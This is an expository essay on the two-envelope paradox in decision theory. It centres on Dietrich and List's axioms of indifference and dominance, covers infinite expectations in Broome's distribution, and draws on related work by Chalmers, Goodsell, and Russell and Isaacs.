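# Dietrich and List's axiomatic treatment of the two-envelope paradox

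## The game in which switching always looks better

The two-envelope paradox is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally under uncertainty. Someone puts a sum of money in one of two identical envelopes and twice that sum in the other, shuffles them and gives you one. Before you open it you may switch to the other, and you care only about ending up with more money. Switching seems pointless, since you have the same information about both envelopes. Yet a short calculation appears to show that the other envelope is worth more on average than yours, and once you have switched, the same calculation appears to favour switching back.

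Gill (2020), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, traces the puzzle to the Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik, who described two men betting on whose necktie is cheaper, each convinced that the bet favours him. The envelope version first appeared in papers by Sandy Zabell and Barry Nalebuff at the end of the 1980s, and philosophers, statisticians and economists have proposed solutions ever since.

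In *The Two-Envelope Paradox* (*Mind*, 2005), the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend two verdicts that look incompatible. The first is that you should have no preference between the envelopes while both are sealed. The second is that you should strictly prefer the other envelope once you know the amount in yours, whatever it is. They hold that the verdicts conflict only if one adds a further principle about preference, which they reject. The second verdict requires a version of the game in which the argument for switching still holds when the arithmetic is done correctly, and in the familiar version it does not.

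### The naive argument

X is the amount in your envelope, and Y is the amount in the other. Each is a lottery, an option whose payoff depends on the state of the world. A state specifies every relevant fact, so here it is a pair (x, y) giving both amounts. The expected value of a lottery is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

If your envelope holds x, the other holds either 2x or x/2. You got your envelope at random, so each possibility seems to have probability 1/2. The expected value of the other envelope is then ½ · 2x + ½ · x/2 = 1.25x, so switching looks better whatever x is.

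The mistake is in giving each case a probability of one half. Clark and Shackel point out in *The Two-envelope Paradox* (2000) that shuffling makes (x, 2x) and (2x, x) equally probable, because they are the same two sums in a different order. But the calculation needs (x, 2x) and (x, x/2) to be equally probable. Those pairs have different totals, and shuffling doesn't affect how likely the person filling the envelopes was to choose one total over the other.

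Suppose the envelopes hold 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 4 and 8, or 8 and 16 dollars, with equal probability. If you hold 2, 4 or 8, the naive figure is right, and the other envelope is worth 1.25 times yours on average. If you hold 1, you are certain to gain 1 by switching. If you hold 16, you are certain to lose 8. You hold 16 only one time in eight, but that loss is large enough to cancel the average gains from all the other cases exactly.

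The argument still fails without an upper limit. For double and half to be equally likely at every amount, each pair of sums would have to be as probable as the next pair up, without end, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. Gill proves more generally that the amount in your envelope is evidence about whether you have the larger sum, so no genuine probability distribution makes the odds even at every amount. If the means are finite, you expect more in your envelope given that it is the larger than given that it is the smaller. If the means are infinite, he first applies an increasing function such as the arctangent, which keeps the amounts in order but confines them to a bounded range, and then the same reasoning applies.

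The other envelope is worth more than yours on average whenever the chance that it holds double is above 1/3, so the switcher doesn't need even odds. Could a distribution keep that chance above 1/3 whatever amount your envelope holds?

Switching can't look better for every amount if the mean is finite. Suppose that E(Y | X = x), the expected value of the other envelope given that yours holds x, exceeds x for every x. Averaging both sides over the possible values of x gives E(Y) > E(X). But shuffling gives X and Y the same probability distribution, so E(Y) = E(X), which is a contradiction. If both averages are infinite, averaging no longer gives a strict inequality, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

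### Broome's distribution

That leaves distributions with an infinite mean, and some of them do favour switching at every amount. Broome (1995), in *The two-envelope paradox*, described distributions of this kind, against the suggestion that anyone with definite prior probabilities for the sums would escape the puzzle. Dietrich and List use one of his examples. The amounts are powers of 2, starting from 1 dollar, and for every k = 0, 1, 2, …

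P(X = 2^k and Y = 2^(k+1)) = P(X = 2^(k+1) and Y = 2^k) = 2^(k−1) / 3^(k+1).

The amounts in the envelopes can be generated with a biased coin that lands tails two times in three. The first amount starts at 1 dollar and doubles with every tail until the first head. That amount goes into one envelope and twice as much goes into the other, and then the envelopes are shuffled. The probabilities of all the possible amounts for the first envelope add up to 1.

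Now open your envelope and suppose it holds 2. Either the other holds 4, a state with prior probability 1/9, or it holds 1, a state with prior probability 1/6. Those stand in the ratio 2 to 3, so the chance of doubling is 2/5 and the chance of halving 3/5. The ratio is the same at every amount above 1, because each pair of sums is two-thirds as probable as the pair below it. For X = x with x greater than 1, therefore,

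E(Y | X = x) = 2/5 · 2x + 3/5 · x/2 = 0.8x + 0.3x = 1.1x.

If you find 1 dollar, the other envelope must hold 2. If you find any larger amount, you are more likely to lose than to win by switching, but the win would be twice the size of the loss, so switching gains you 10 per cent on average. This calculation avoids the naive mistake, because the probabilities are proper and each expected value concerns at most two outcomes.

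### Infinite and undefined expectations

The simplest lottery with an infinite expected value is the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli made famous in 1738. The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2^n dollars if that happens on toss n. Stopping on the first toss contributes ½ · 2 = 1 to the expected value, stopping on the second contributes ¼ · 4 = 1, and so on, so the total, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, is infinite. Yet every possible prize is finite, and the prize is usually small. The chance of winning no more than 4 dollars is 3/4, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes.

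Expected values are of little use for comparing options when they are infinite. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, observes that the standard theory assigns the same value, plus infinity, to the St Petersburg gamble, to a one-half chance of playing it, and to a version with every prize doubled. In Broome's game, the smaller sum has expected value 1/3 + 4/9 + 16/27 + …, where each term is four-thirds of the one before, so E(X) and E(Y) are both infinite too.

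The expected gain from switching, E(Y − X), is undefined. Dietrich and List define the expected value of a lottery as the sum of its probability-weighted payoffs, provided that this sum does not depend on the order in which the terms are added. Otherwise, the expected value is undefined. An easy way to test for this is to sum the gains and the losses separately, as Ackermans (2025) does in his definition in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*. If only the gains sum to infinity, the expected value is plus infinity, but if the losses do too, the result is infinity minus infinity, which has no defined value.

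In Broome's game both do. The first few states look like this:

| State (X, Y) | Probability | Gain from switching | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1/6 | +1 | +1/6 |
| (2, 1) | 1/6 | −1 | −1/6 |
| (2, 4) | 1/9 | +2 | +2/9 |
| (4, 2) | 1/9 | −2 | −2/9 |
| (4, 8) | 2/27 | +4 | +8/27 |
| (8, 4) | 2/27 | −4 | −8/27 |

The weighted gains and losses both grow by a factor of 4/3 from one pair to the next. Adding them in the order of the table gives running totals of 1/6, 0, 2/9, 0, 8/27, 0 and so on, which do not converge.

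Grouping the states into events first can make the choice look settled. An event is a set of one or more states, and a partition is a set of events, exactly one of which must occur. Three partitions matter here.

- Collect the states by X, the amount in your own envelope. The event X = 1 contributes +1/6. The event X = 2 contains (2, 1) and (2, 4) and contributes −1/6 + 2/9 = +1/18. The event X = 4 contributes −2/9 + 8/27 = +2/27. Every event contributes a positive amount, from X = 2 onwards each amount is larger than the one before, and the sum runs to plus infinity.
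- Collect them by Y, the amount in the other envelope, and each sign flips. The sum begins −1/6 − 1/18 − 2/27 and runs to minus infinity.
- Collect them by the total X + Y. Each event then contains one gain and the equally probable loss of the same size, so every event contributes zero and so does the sum.

Norton (1998), in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*, worked through these groupings for a family of distributions that includes Broome's and concluded that all three sums are illusions. He also considered repeated play. If you always switch in the games where you hold 16 dollars, you gain an average of 1.60 dollars per game, and switching also gains on average for every other amount. But over all games together, the average gain does not settle down, because rare, enormous wins and losses keep disrupting it. For any bound, however large, the chance is better than even in the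 long run that the average gain or loss per game exceeds it. So "you gain on average" is true for each amount taken separately but has no stable meaning for the sealed game.

### The dispute over the sealed envelopes

Clark and Shackel nevertheless thought that one of the three sums, zero, was correct. The sum of an infinite series is by definition the limit of its partial sums, so they considered what each partial sum includes. If the states are grouped by X and the sum stops after X = 8, it includes the gain in the state (8, 16) but omits the equally probable loss in (16, 8). If they are grouped by Y and the sum stops after Y = 8, it includes that loss but omits the gain. Only grouping by totals keeps each gain together with its matching loss at every stage, which they believed the symmetry of the game requires.

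Dietrich and List argued from an example they credit to Robert Black. In it the state (1, 2) has probability 1/12, (2, 4) has 1/6 and (4, 8) has 11/96, again with equal probabilities for the reversed pairs. As in Broome's game, each envelope has an infinite mean and switching looks better at every amount. The difference that matters to them is that the sum by X now climbs towards 7/12 and the sum by Y falls towards −7/12. These finite totals are harder to dismiss than the infinite ones in Broome's game, which someone might reject on the ground that infinity is not a real answer.

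Meacham and Weisberg (2003), in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*, objected that standard decision theory ranks switching by E(Y − X), which is undefined, so the theory does not rank switching against keeping. Averaging over groups of outcomes is a different method that needs its own defence, and they found the defence circular. The complete series contains a matching loss for each gain, but this does not settle which terms belong together in a partial sum, which is the point in dispute. They also argued that if the symmetry of the game is reason enough to treat the envelopes alike, it is reason enough to conclude directly that they are equally good, and applying the same intuition to a series is "an unmotivated mathematical epicycle".

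Clark and Shackel replied in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure* that an expected value requires only that the series converge, not that it converge in every order. Their critics have the stronger case here, since Ackermans notes that the textbook definition does require absolute convergence, and both sides agree that E(Y − X) is undefined in the games at issue. Clark and Shackel also argued that computing an expectation by first conditioning on something is routine in probability theory. It is, but it is safe only where every way of conditioning gives the same result. Ackermans adds that the average of E(Y − X | X) is what you currently expect to think of switching after you have looked, which differs from the gain on switching now.

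Dietrich and List's most interesting answer is a second game, in which the first envelope is filled according to the probabilities from their example and the other is then filled with half or double that amount, using the matching odds. They say that you should switch in this game, and that the sum by X gives the right answer here, as the sum by totals does in the shuffled game. On their view, the correct grouping depends on how the envelopes were filled. This explains why they don't consider their choice arbitrary, but it also creates a serious problem. Every pair of amounts has the same probability in both games, yet an agent who takes their advice must prefer the other envelope in the second game and be indifferent in the shuffled one.

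The two sides also disagreed about the opened envelope. Clark and Shackel held that you should remain indifferent after looking, unless you find the minimum, because a general policy of switching brings no advantage and looking does not change what the envelopes contain. Meacham and Weisberg replied that once you know your amount, the expected gain from switching is a positive sum of two terms, and averages over amounts you do not hold are irrelevant. Their reply seems right. In Clark and Shackel's example, if you find 4, the expected amount in the other envelope is 4 4/9, and problems with infinite series do not affect that figure.

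Dietrich and List agreed with Meacham and Weisberg about the circularity, and accepted that expectations alone do not rank the sealed envelopes. But they thought indifference between two indistinguishable envelopes was plainly correct, and were surprised that nobody had yet derived it from axioms, which are general principles about preference that require no infinite sum.

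## The axioms and what follows from them

In their 2005 paper, Dietrich and List derive indifference between the envelopes before either is opened from a principle about preference, without reasoning about infinite expected values. They then explain why this indifference seems to conflict with switching after you look inside one.

### The shortcut through infinite expectations

Indifference also follows more quickly from comparing E(X) and E(Y) directly. Both are plus infinity and therefore equal, although E(Y − X) is undefined, so an agent who ranks lotteries by expected value even in infinite cases will be indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* uses the same equality to deny that the other envelope has the higher expected value overall.

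Dietrich and List don't take this shortcut because it treats too many lotteries as equally good. For example, X + 1 pays a dollar more than X in every state, but both have infinite expected value, so the shortcut makes you indifferent between them. Dietrich and List concede that some people may accept this, but they think it reasonable to prefer X + 1. They want a case for indifference between the envelopes that doesn't require giving up that preference.

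The same difficulty arises for the St Petersburg gamble. Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, compares it with the philosopher Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game, which pays one unit more however the coin lands. Colyvan proposes comparing two lotteries by the expected value of the difference between them. Here that difference is always 1, so Petrograd is better, and X + 1 is better than X for the same reason. But this method doesn't work for the envelopes, because Y − X has no expected value. Expectation reasoning therefore either counts X and X + 1 as equally good or leaves X and Y unranked.

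### Equal distributions and indifference

L ≽ M means that you weakly prefer lottery L to lottery M, that is, you consider L at least as good. Strict preference, L ≻ M, means that L ≽ M but not M ≽ L. Indifference, L ~ M, means that both L ≽ M and M ≽ L. You also have preferences given any event you might learn about, and the axioms apply to those too, with conditional probabilities in place of the original ones.

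The axiom that does the work for the sealed envelopes is the indifference principle:

If P(L = x) = P(M = x) for every amount x, then L ~ M.

Meacham defends a closely related principle and lists some differences between gambles that it treats as irrelevant, such as whether a prize comes in dollars or pounds, or whether a coin or a die decides it. Dietrich and List argue that the payoff is by definition all you care about, so a strict preference needs at least one payoff that is more likely under one lottery than under the other. They trace the principle back to what they regard as a more fundamental one, independence of non-payoff characteristics, on which your preference between two lotteries depends only on their distributions. Formally, if L and L* have the same distribution, and M and M* have the same distribution, then

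L ≽ M if and only if L* ≽ M*.

The two principles are equivalent if your preferences are reflexive (L ≽ L for every L) and transitive (if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N).

We first assume the indifference principle, which gives L ~ L* and M ~ M*. If L ≽ M, then L* ≽ L ≽ M ≽ M*, so L* ≽ M* by transitivity. The converse follows by exchanging the starred and unstarred lotteries.

Now assume independence, and let L and M have the same distribution. Replacing M with L changes no distribution, so L ≽ M and M ≽ L each hold if and only if L ≽ L does. Since L ≽ L holds by reflexivity, both hold, and therefore L ~ M.

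Because the principles are equivalent, independence can't reassure someone who doubts both. The proof shows that such a person has to reject the idea that only the probabilities of the payoffs matter. Neither principle requires a particular attitude to risk, so a very cautious agent can satisfy them as easily as a reckless one.

It remains to check that X and Y have the same distribution. Your envelope holds 1 dollar only in the state (1, 2), and the other holds 1 dollar only in the state (2, 1). Both states have probability 1/6. For k = 1, 2, 3, … your envelope holds 2^k in two states, one where the other envelope has double and one where it has half:

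P(X = 2^k) = P(X = 2^k and Y = 2^(k+1)) + P(X = 2^k and Y = 2^(k−1)) = 2^(k−1)/3^(k+1) + 2^(k−2)/3^k.

P(Y = 2^k) is the sum of the probabilities of the two reversed states, which are the same two numbers that sum to P(X = 2^k). For instance, each envelope has a 1/9 + 1/6 = 5/18 chance of containing 2 dollars. The indifference principle therefore gives X ~ Y, meaning indifference between the two envelopes before opening.

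This proof requires only that each pair of amounts be as probable as the reversed pair. It doesn't depend on the infinite means, and it holds for any two shuffled envelopes, whatever amounts they contain. The indifference principle therefore also rules out the advice to switch in the unshuffled game, where someone fills one envelope first and then fills the other based on the first amount.

### Finite expectations and switching

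For the opened envelope Dietrich and List use finite expectation maximization:

If E(L) and E(M) are both finite, then L ≽ M if and only if E(L) ≥ E(M).

Their preprint of May 2004 has only half of this, that L ≽ M whenever E(L) ≥ E(M). Taken literally, that half is too weak. Someone who is indifferent between all lotteries, whatever they learn, satisfies it, because indifference includes weak preference in both directions, but they never strictly prefer to switch. The derivation also needs a strict preference for the lottery with the higher expected value. Dietrich and List plainly intend this, since they take switching to follow immediately and say that only risk-neutral agents, who value a gamble at its average payoff, satisfy the axiom.

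Once you have looked, X is a sure x dollars, while Y has an expected value of 2 dollars if x is 1 and 1.1x dollars if x is larger. Both expected values are finite and Y's is higher, so Y ≻ X whatever you find, which is the conclusion called "switch after opening".

The two verdicts rest on different axioms. While the envelopes are sealed, the lotteries have equal distributions and infinite means, so only the indifference principle applies. Once you have looked inside one, the means are finite but the distributions differ, so only finite expectation maximization applies. When means are finite, the indifference principle adds nothing to finite expectation maximization, because lotteries with the same distribution have the same mean.

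A variant of the game needs one more axiom. Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, imagines two envelopes that someone fills by separate runs of the St Petersburg procedure. Whatever you find in yours, the expected value of the other is still infinite, so you will want to switch. Finite expectation maximization can't establish this by itself, since one of the two expectations is not finite. But Dietrich and List also suggest keeping the state-wise dominance principle:

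If L ≻ M given every single state, then L ≻ M.

Suppose you find 4 dollars in Chalmers's game, and imagine a reduced version of the other envelope, with its prize capped at 32 dollars and then lowered by 1 dollar. The cap brings the expected value down to 6 dollars, and the deduction brings it to 5, so you prefer the reduced version to your 4 dollars. The real envelope pays more than the reduced version in every state, so by state-wise dominance and transitivity you also prefer the real envelope to your 4 dollars. The same argument works for any amount you might find, if the cap is high enough.

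State-wise dominance also implies that X + 1 ≻ X and Y + 1 ≻ Y. The indifference principle gives Y ~ X, so by transitivity Y + 1 ≻ X, even though in the state (4, 2) Y + 1 pays only 3 dollars and X pays 4. Y + 1 stochastically dominates X, which means that it has at least as high a chance of exceeding any given amount, and a higher chance of exceeding some amount. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, notes that a general preference for stochastically dominant lotteries follows from dominance and indifference principles of these kinds.

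### How event-wise dominance produces the contradiction

So far nothing contradicts anything else. The trouble comes with the event-wise dominance principle:

For any partition into non-empty events, if L ≻ M given each event in the partition, then L ≻ M.

The possible amounts in your own envelope define a partition of events. *Switch after opening* requires Y ≻ X given each of these events, so Y ≻ X by *event-wise dominance*. This contradicts *indifference before opening*, which implies X ≽ Y.

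Chalmers had already located the faulty step in the informal argument here. He stated it as a principle about preference and as a principle about expected values. On the second version, an expected gain that is positive given every value of some unknown quantity must be positive overall. Meacham and Weisberg relied on the failure of this second version when they denied that switching after looking commits you to switching before. But that failure alone doesn't refute event-wise dominance. A defender could accept that expected gains can be positive across the partition without being positive overall, and reply that in such cases preferences should follow the partition instead.

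Dietrich and List answer this reply in a footnote, without using the indifference principle. They partition the states by Y, the amount in the other envelope. The game is symmetric, so E(X | Y = y) exceeds y for every y. Finite expectation maximization then gives X ≻ Y conditional on each value of Y, and event-wise dominance gives X ≻ Y overall. But the partition by X gave Y ≻ X. Strict preference cannot, by definition, hold in both directions, so event-wise dominance and finite expectation maximization are inconsistent by themselves once Broome's lotteries are among the options. The opposite preferences correspond to the opposite totals Norton obtained by grouping the gains and losses in the same two ways.

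This is the stronger result. Giving up indifference between the sealed envelopes does not help preserve event-wise dominance. Anyone who defends event-wise dominance has to either reject expectation maximization, even for gambles with one or two possible payoffs (the only ones the proof compares), or deny that a rational agent can face amounts distributed like this. The proof doesn't assume that preferences are transitive or that every pair of lotteries is comparable.

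Goodsell reaches a similar conclusion about the Countable Sure Thing Principle, a close relative of event-wise dominance that also covers weak preference, by way of three St Petersburg gambles:

- Gamble A pays 2^n if the first tail comes on toss n.
- Gamble B uses the same coin but ignores the first toss and starts counting at the second.
- Gamble C works like A but uses a separate coin.

If B pays 2^n, then A pays either 2 or 2^(n+1) with equal probability, which averages 2^n + 1. So A is better than B given every payoff of B, and by the principle A ≻ B overall. If we group the states by the larger of the payoffs from A and C, then within each group both gambles have finitely many possible payoffs and the same distribution. We are therefore indifferent between them within each group, and the principle extends this to A ~ C. The same reasoning gives B ~ C, so A ~ B by transitivity, which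 contradicts A ≻ B. This argument assumes indifference between equally distributed lotteries only when they have finitely many possible payoffs.

### A ranking that satisfies the other axioms

Dietrich and List state that no contradiction remains without event-wise dominance, but they don't construct a set of preferences to prove it. A simple set is enough. It covers every lottery that pays a non-negative amount in each state of Broome's game, where every state has positive probability, and it ranks these lotteries as follows.

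- If both expected values are finite, the lottery with the higher one is better, and equal values make a tie.
- A lottery with an infinite expected value is better than any lottery with a finite one.
- If both expected values are infinite, L ≽ M exactly when P(L > t) ≥ P(M > t) for every amount t.

For preferences given an event, apply the same rules to the conditional probabilities.

This ranking is reflexive and transitive, and it satisfies finite expectation maximization by construction. Lotteries with the same distribution always tie, so it satisfies the indifference principle. It also satisfies state-wise dominance. Given a single state, every lottery is a sure amount, so a strict preference for L given every state means that L pays more than M in every state. If M has a finite mean, L has a higher finite mean or an infinite one, and is better either way. If M has an infinite mean, so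 does L, and L exceeds any given amount in every state where M does. Let t be what M pays in some state. In that state L exceeds t and M does not, so L has a strictly higher chance of exceeding t, and L ≻ M.

X, the amount in your envelope, and Y, the amount in the other, are therefore equally good while the envelopes are sealed, but Y is better given any particular amount in yours. X + 1 is better than X, because X + 1 is certain to exceed 1 dollar, while X exceeds 1 dollar with probability only 5/6. The axioms are consistent.

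However, the ranking is not a very good theory of choice. The axioms permit it to leave some pairs of lotteries unranked, and as a result it violates event-wise dominance even for a partition into two events. For example, one lottery pays Y if your envelope holds $2, and X plus ten cents if it holds anything else. This lottery is better than X both given that X is 2 and given that it is not. But neither ranks above the other, because the lottery has a lower chance than X of exceeding $1.50 (2/3 compared with 5/6) and a higher chance of exceeding $2 (2/3 compared with 5/9).

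Goodsell proves that this loss is avoidable. His theory makes all lotteries comparable, respects stochastic dominance, and keeps Leonard Savage's Sure-Thing principle. Under that principle, if you are indifferent between two lotteries given some event, your overall preference between them matches your preference given that the event does not occur. Applying the principle repeatedly yields dominance over any finite partition. He shows that the theory is consistent with unbounded value and remains so when one adds expectation maximization for all lotteries with finite means.

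For each t, Goodsell caps the payoffs by replacing any above t with t and any below −t with −t, so that every lottery has a finite expected value. Lottery L is then at least as good as M if its capped expected value is at least as high for every sufficiently large t. For some pairs, the lottery with the higher capped value keeps changing as t grows, and Goodsell uses an ultrafilter, a set-theoretic device, to settle all such cases in a mutually consistent way. A lottery that pays n with probability 1/2^n has an expected value of 2, but its capped values all fall slightly short of 2, so this rule alone would rank it below a guaranteed payoff of 2. To correct this, Goodsell treats lotteries as tied when the gap between their capped values approaches zero as t grows.

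The conflict with event-wise dominance therefore arises only for partitions into infinitely many events. Suppose you can commit in advance to one of a series of plans: switch if you find 1 dollar, switch if you find at most 2, switch if you find at most 4, and so on. By the Sure-Thing principle, each plan is strictly better than the one before it, because the two differ only in one event, given which switching is better. All of them are better than keeping your envelope. The series approaches the plan of switching whatever you find, but that plan amounts to choosing Y, and Y ~ X, so it is worse than every plan in the series.

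State-wise dominance also leads to a reversal between strict preferences. Suppose someone offers to add 5 per cent to whatever your envelope holds if you keep it. While the envelopes are sealed, 1.05X ≻ X by dominance and X ~ Y, so you strictly prefer to keep yours. If you look and find 1 dollar, keeping is worth 1.05 and switching is worth 2. If you find any larger x, keeping is worth 1.05x and switching is worth 1.1x on average. You therefore strictly prefer to keep your envelope before you look, even though you know you will want to switch afterwards.

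## Giving up dominance across events

Much of the appeal of event-wise dominance comes from its resemblance to state-wise dominance. Dietrich and List object that an event can contain several states, and different lotteries may be better in different states.

In Broome's game, the event X = 2 contains the states (2, 4) and (2, 1). Given the event, you prefer the other envelope, but given the state (2, 1), you prefer your own. Every other event in the partition also contains a state where switching loses, except X = 1, which contains only one state. Switching is better given each event, yet it loses half the time. Dietrich and List conclude that dominance across events lacks what makes dominance reasoning compelling. They are willing to keep state-wise dominance, which doesn't have this fault.

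This explains why event-wise dominance seems safer than it is, but it doesn't show that the principle is false. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two dice you roll, and with either die you win 3 dollars on an even number and lose 1 dollar on an odd one. The bet is worth taking given heads and given tails, so it is worth taking. That inference is sound, even though both events contain states in which you lose. The stronger argument against the principle is that it contradicts finite expectation maximization, as Dietrich and List point out in their footnote. We still have to explain why the same inference works for the dice but fails for the envelopes.

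### Infinite partitions

One difference is that the coin toss has two outcomes, while your envelope has infinitely many possible amounts. Rawling's *Perspectives on a Pair of Envelopes* (1997) had already described the paradox as a failure of dominance over infinite partitions when expected values are infinite. Arntzenius and McCarthy's *The Two Envelope Paradox and Infinite Expectations*, published the same year, traced it to the connection between conditional and unconditional expectations.

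Rawling also found that dominance can fail with bounded payoffs if probabilities are only finitely additive. Standard probability theory is countably additive, so the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Some theorists drop this requirement to describe a random choice among all the whole numbers in which each is equally likely. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) divides the numbers into the sets {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on. Each set has one odd number and two even ones, so the chance of an odd number is 1/3 given any set, but 1/2 overall.

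A bet that wins 3 dollars on an odd number and loses 2 on an even one has an expected value of plus 50 cents overall but about minus 33 cents given each set. Event-wise dominance therefore requires refusing a favourable bet with only two possible payoffs. Anyone who allows such probabilities can't save the principle by capping value.

Chalmers's game with two independent St Petersburg envelopes keeps standard probabilities and makes the failure easier to see. You learn nothing about the other envelope from the amount in yours, and you want to switch after looking only because any finite amount is less than the infinite expected value. Chalmers compares switching to running the procedure again. Once you know your result, you would want another try whatever it was, but before you know it, another try is worth no more than the one you have.

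### When you can average over events

For an agent who ranks lotteries by expected gain, event-wise dominance rests on the law of total expectation. If the events E₁, E₂, … form a partition, then

E(Y − X) = P(E₁) · E(Y − X | E₁) + P(E₂) · E(Y − X | E₂) + …

The law holds whenever E(Y − X) is finite. If switching has a positive expected gain given each event, each term on the right is positive, so E(Y − X) is positive, which is why the inference works for the dice.

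In Broome's game, E(Y − X) is undefined, so it cannot equal the series on the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the inference that fails here the conglomerability of expected utility.

The same failure occurs whenever the gains and losses both sum to infinity. Chalmers points out that you can always regroup such a series so that every group is positive, or so that every group is negative. To make every group positive, you group the first loss with enough gains to outweigh it, the next loss with enough of the remaining gains, and so on. You never run out of gains, because they sum to infinity. Swapping the roles of gains and losses makes every group negative.

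Each group contains finitely many states, so both lotteries have finite expected values given that group, and finite expectation maximization ranks them. Event-wise dominance then favours one lottery under the first grouping and the other under the second. The same conflict arises for every pair of lotteries whose difference has an undefined expected value, whether or not the game is symmetrical.

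### How much of the principle can stay

Chalmers suggested that the principle might hold where all expected values are finite and the series converge absolutely. He thought a weaker restriction might be enough, and left open what the weakest one is. A natural candidate would keep event-wise dominance for any two lotteries whose difference has a defined expected value, even if the lotteries have infinite means.

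This restricted principle justifies a sensible choice that Dietrich and List's axioms don't. Suppose someone offers to toss a fair coin and either add 3 dollars to your sealed envelope or take 1 dollar out. Finite expectation maximization doesn't apply because the envelope has an infinite mean, and state-wise dominance doesn't apply because you might lose the toss. The restricted principle implies that you should accept, because the offer is worth 1 dollar on average whatever the envelope holds.

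It is also compatible with the other axioms, because Goodsell's ranking by capped expected values satisfies it. Capping two payoffs never widens the gap between them. So if E(L − M) is finite, the gap between the capped expected values of L and M approaches E(L − M) as the cap rises. If L is better than M given every event, E(L − M) is positive, so L ranks above M in Goodsell's ranking. If E(L − M) is plus infinity, the gap grows without limit and L again ranks above M. Dietrich and List therefore didn't need to reject event-wise dominance for every pair of lotteries.

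Ackermans, who states the principle in terms of expected gains, is more sceptical. He sees some merit in the idea that it fails only when the overall expected gain is undefined, but doubts that it is valid at all. For agents who maximize expected gain, that doubt goes too far, because the principle follows from the law of total expectation whenever the overall expected gain is defined. When it is undefined, the doubt is justified, because the verdict depends on which partition you choose.

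In support, Ackermans cites Chunghyoung Lee's *The Two-envelope Paradox: Asymmetrical Cases* (2013). In Lee's game, someone fills envelope A, then tosses a fair coin to decide whether envelope B gets twice or half as much. The naive calculation is right here, and B is worth 1.25 times A on average, whatever A holds. Lee argues that B is not preferable if the expected values are infinite, although most people conclude that you should prefer it.

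The usual argument for B can fail. Suppose A holds 2^k dollars with probability ¼ · (¾)^k, for k = 0, 1, 2, … If you find 2 dollars or more in B, A holds half as much with probability 16/25 and twice as much with probability 9/25, so A is worth 1.04 times as much as B on average. If you find 1 dollar or 50 cents in B, A certainly holds twice as much. Partitioning by the amount in B therefore favours A, whereas the usual argument partitions by the amount in A and favours B.

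But B might still be better for some other reason. The indifference principle doesn't apply, because the two envelopes have different distributions. B is 25/24 times as likely as A to hold any given amount from 2 dollars up, so Goodsell's ranking puts B above A. Lee's conclusion therefore needs more support than the failure of event-wise dominance.

### The case for keeping it

The dice example is an instance of Savage's Sure-Thing principle, which most decision theorists accept for finite partitions. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that some of the best reasons for accepting it apply equally to infinite partitions. Their Countable Sure Thing Principle covers any partition into events of positive probability. Under this principle, if L is at least as good as M given each event, then L is at least as good overall, and strictly better overall if it is also strictly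 better given at least one event.

Their first reason is that people who violate the principle choose dominated plans, meaning plans that turn out worse than some other available plan in every state. They describe Lin, who values each extra dollar equally and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble. A stranger offers to swap it for 100 dollars and a ticket for a separate St Petersburg gamble. The journey to the stranger's house costs only 50 dollars, so she sets out. On the doorstep she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid 16 dollars. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home without trading, 50 dollars poorer than if she had never left. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid.

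In Broome's game, suppose you can either swap your sealed envelope for the other one, or keep it, look inside and receive 5 cents. Since X ~ Y, and X + 0.05 ≻ X by state-wise dominance, you keep your envelope and take the 5 cents. After you look, someone offers you the other envelope in exchange for yours and 10 cents. If you found 1 dollar, you gain 90 cents by accepting. If you found a larger amount x, you gain 0.1x − 0.10 dollars on average, which is at least 10 cents. So you accept the offer whatever you found, and end up with Y + 0.05 − 0.10 = Y − 0.05. In every state, you have 5 cents less than if you had swapped without looking.

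You could avoid this loss by foreseeing that you will buy the other envelope and swapping at the start. But Russell and Isaacs describe a variant in which even people who plan ahead lose money. Applied to Broome's game, the variant has someone show you the amount in your envelope and then offer you the other for 10 cents, unless you pay 5 cents to prevent this. You know that you would accept the offer and end up with Y − 0.10. While the envelopes are sealed, you prefer X − 0.05 to that, so you pay. Yet you could have seen the amount without paying, declined the offer and kept the whole of X.

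In this variant you also pay to avoid free information, and this is Russell and Isaacs's second reason for the principle. A theorem of the statistician I. J. Good implies that, under suitable idealizations, a standard expected utility maximizer never does this.

Their third reason, which they take from Arntzenius, concerns advice. If a friend shares your aims and started with the same beliefs, but has since learned something they can't tell you, surely you should follow their advice. In Broome's game, a friend who looks into your envelope will advise you to buy the other for 10 cents. You know this before the friend looks, and you would still rather keep yours.

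This third argument is less persuasive than the others, because a second friend could look into the other envelope. Since the game is symmetrical, that friend would advise you to keep yours. Both friends know more than you do, and you can predict that they will disagree, so you can't follow both. Russell and Isaacs could reply that the disagreement reveals a defect in the preferences, since friends who satisfied their principle would never be certain to disagree in this way.

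Giving up indifference between the sealed envelopes wouldn't prevent the sure losses. If you strictly preferred Y, you would swap at the start and avoid the first trap. But someone could instead pay you 5 cents to take Y and look inside, then offer you X back for 10 cents. You would accept and end up with X − 0.05, when you could have kept X. Russell and Isaacs exchange the two tickets in the same way to show that their argument doesn't depend on how Lin ranks them. So the losses come from maximizing expected value after looking, however you rank the sealed envelopes.

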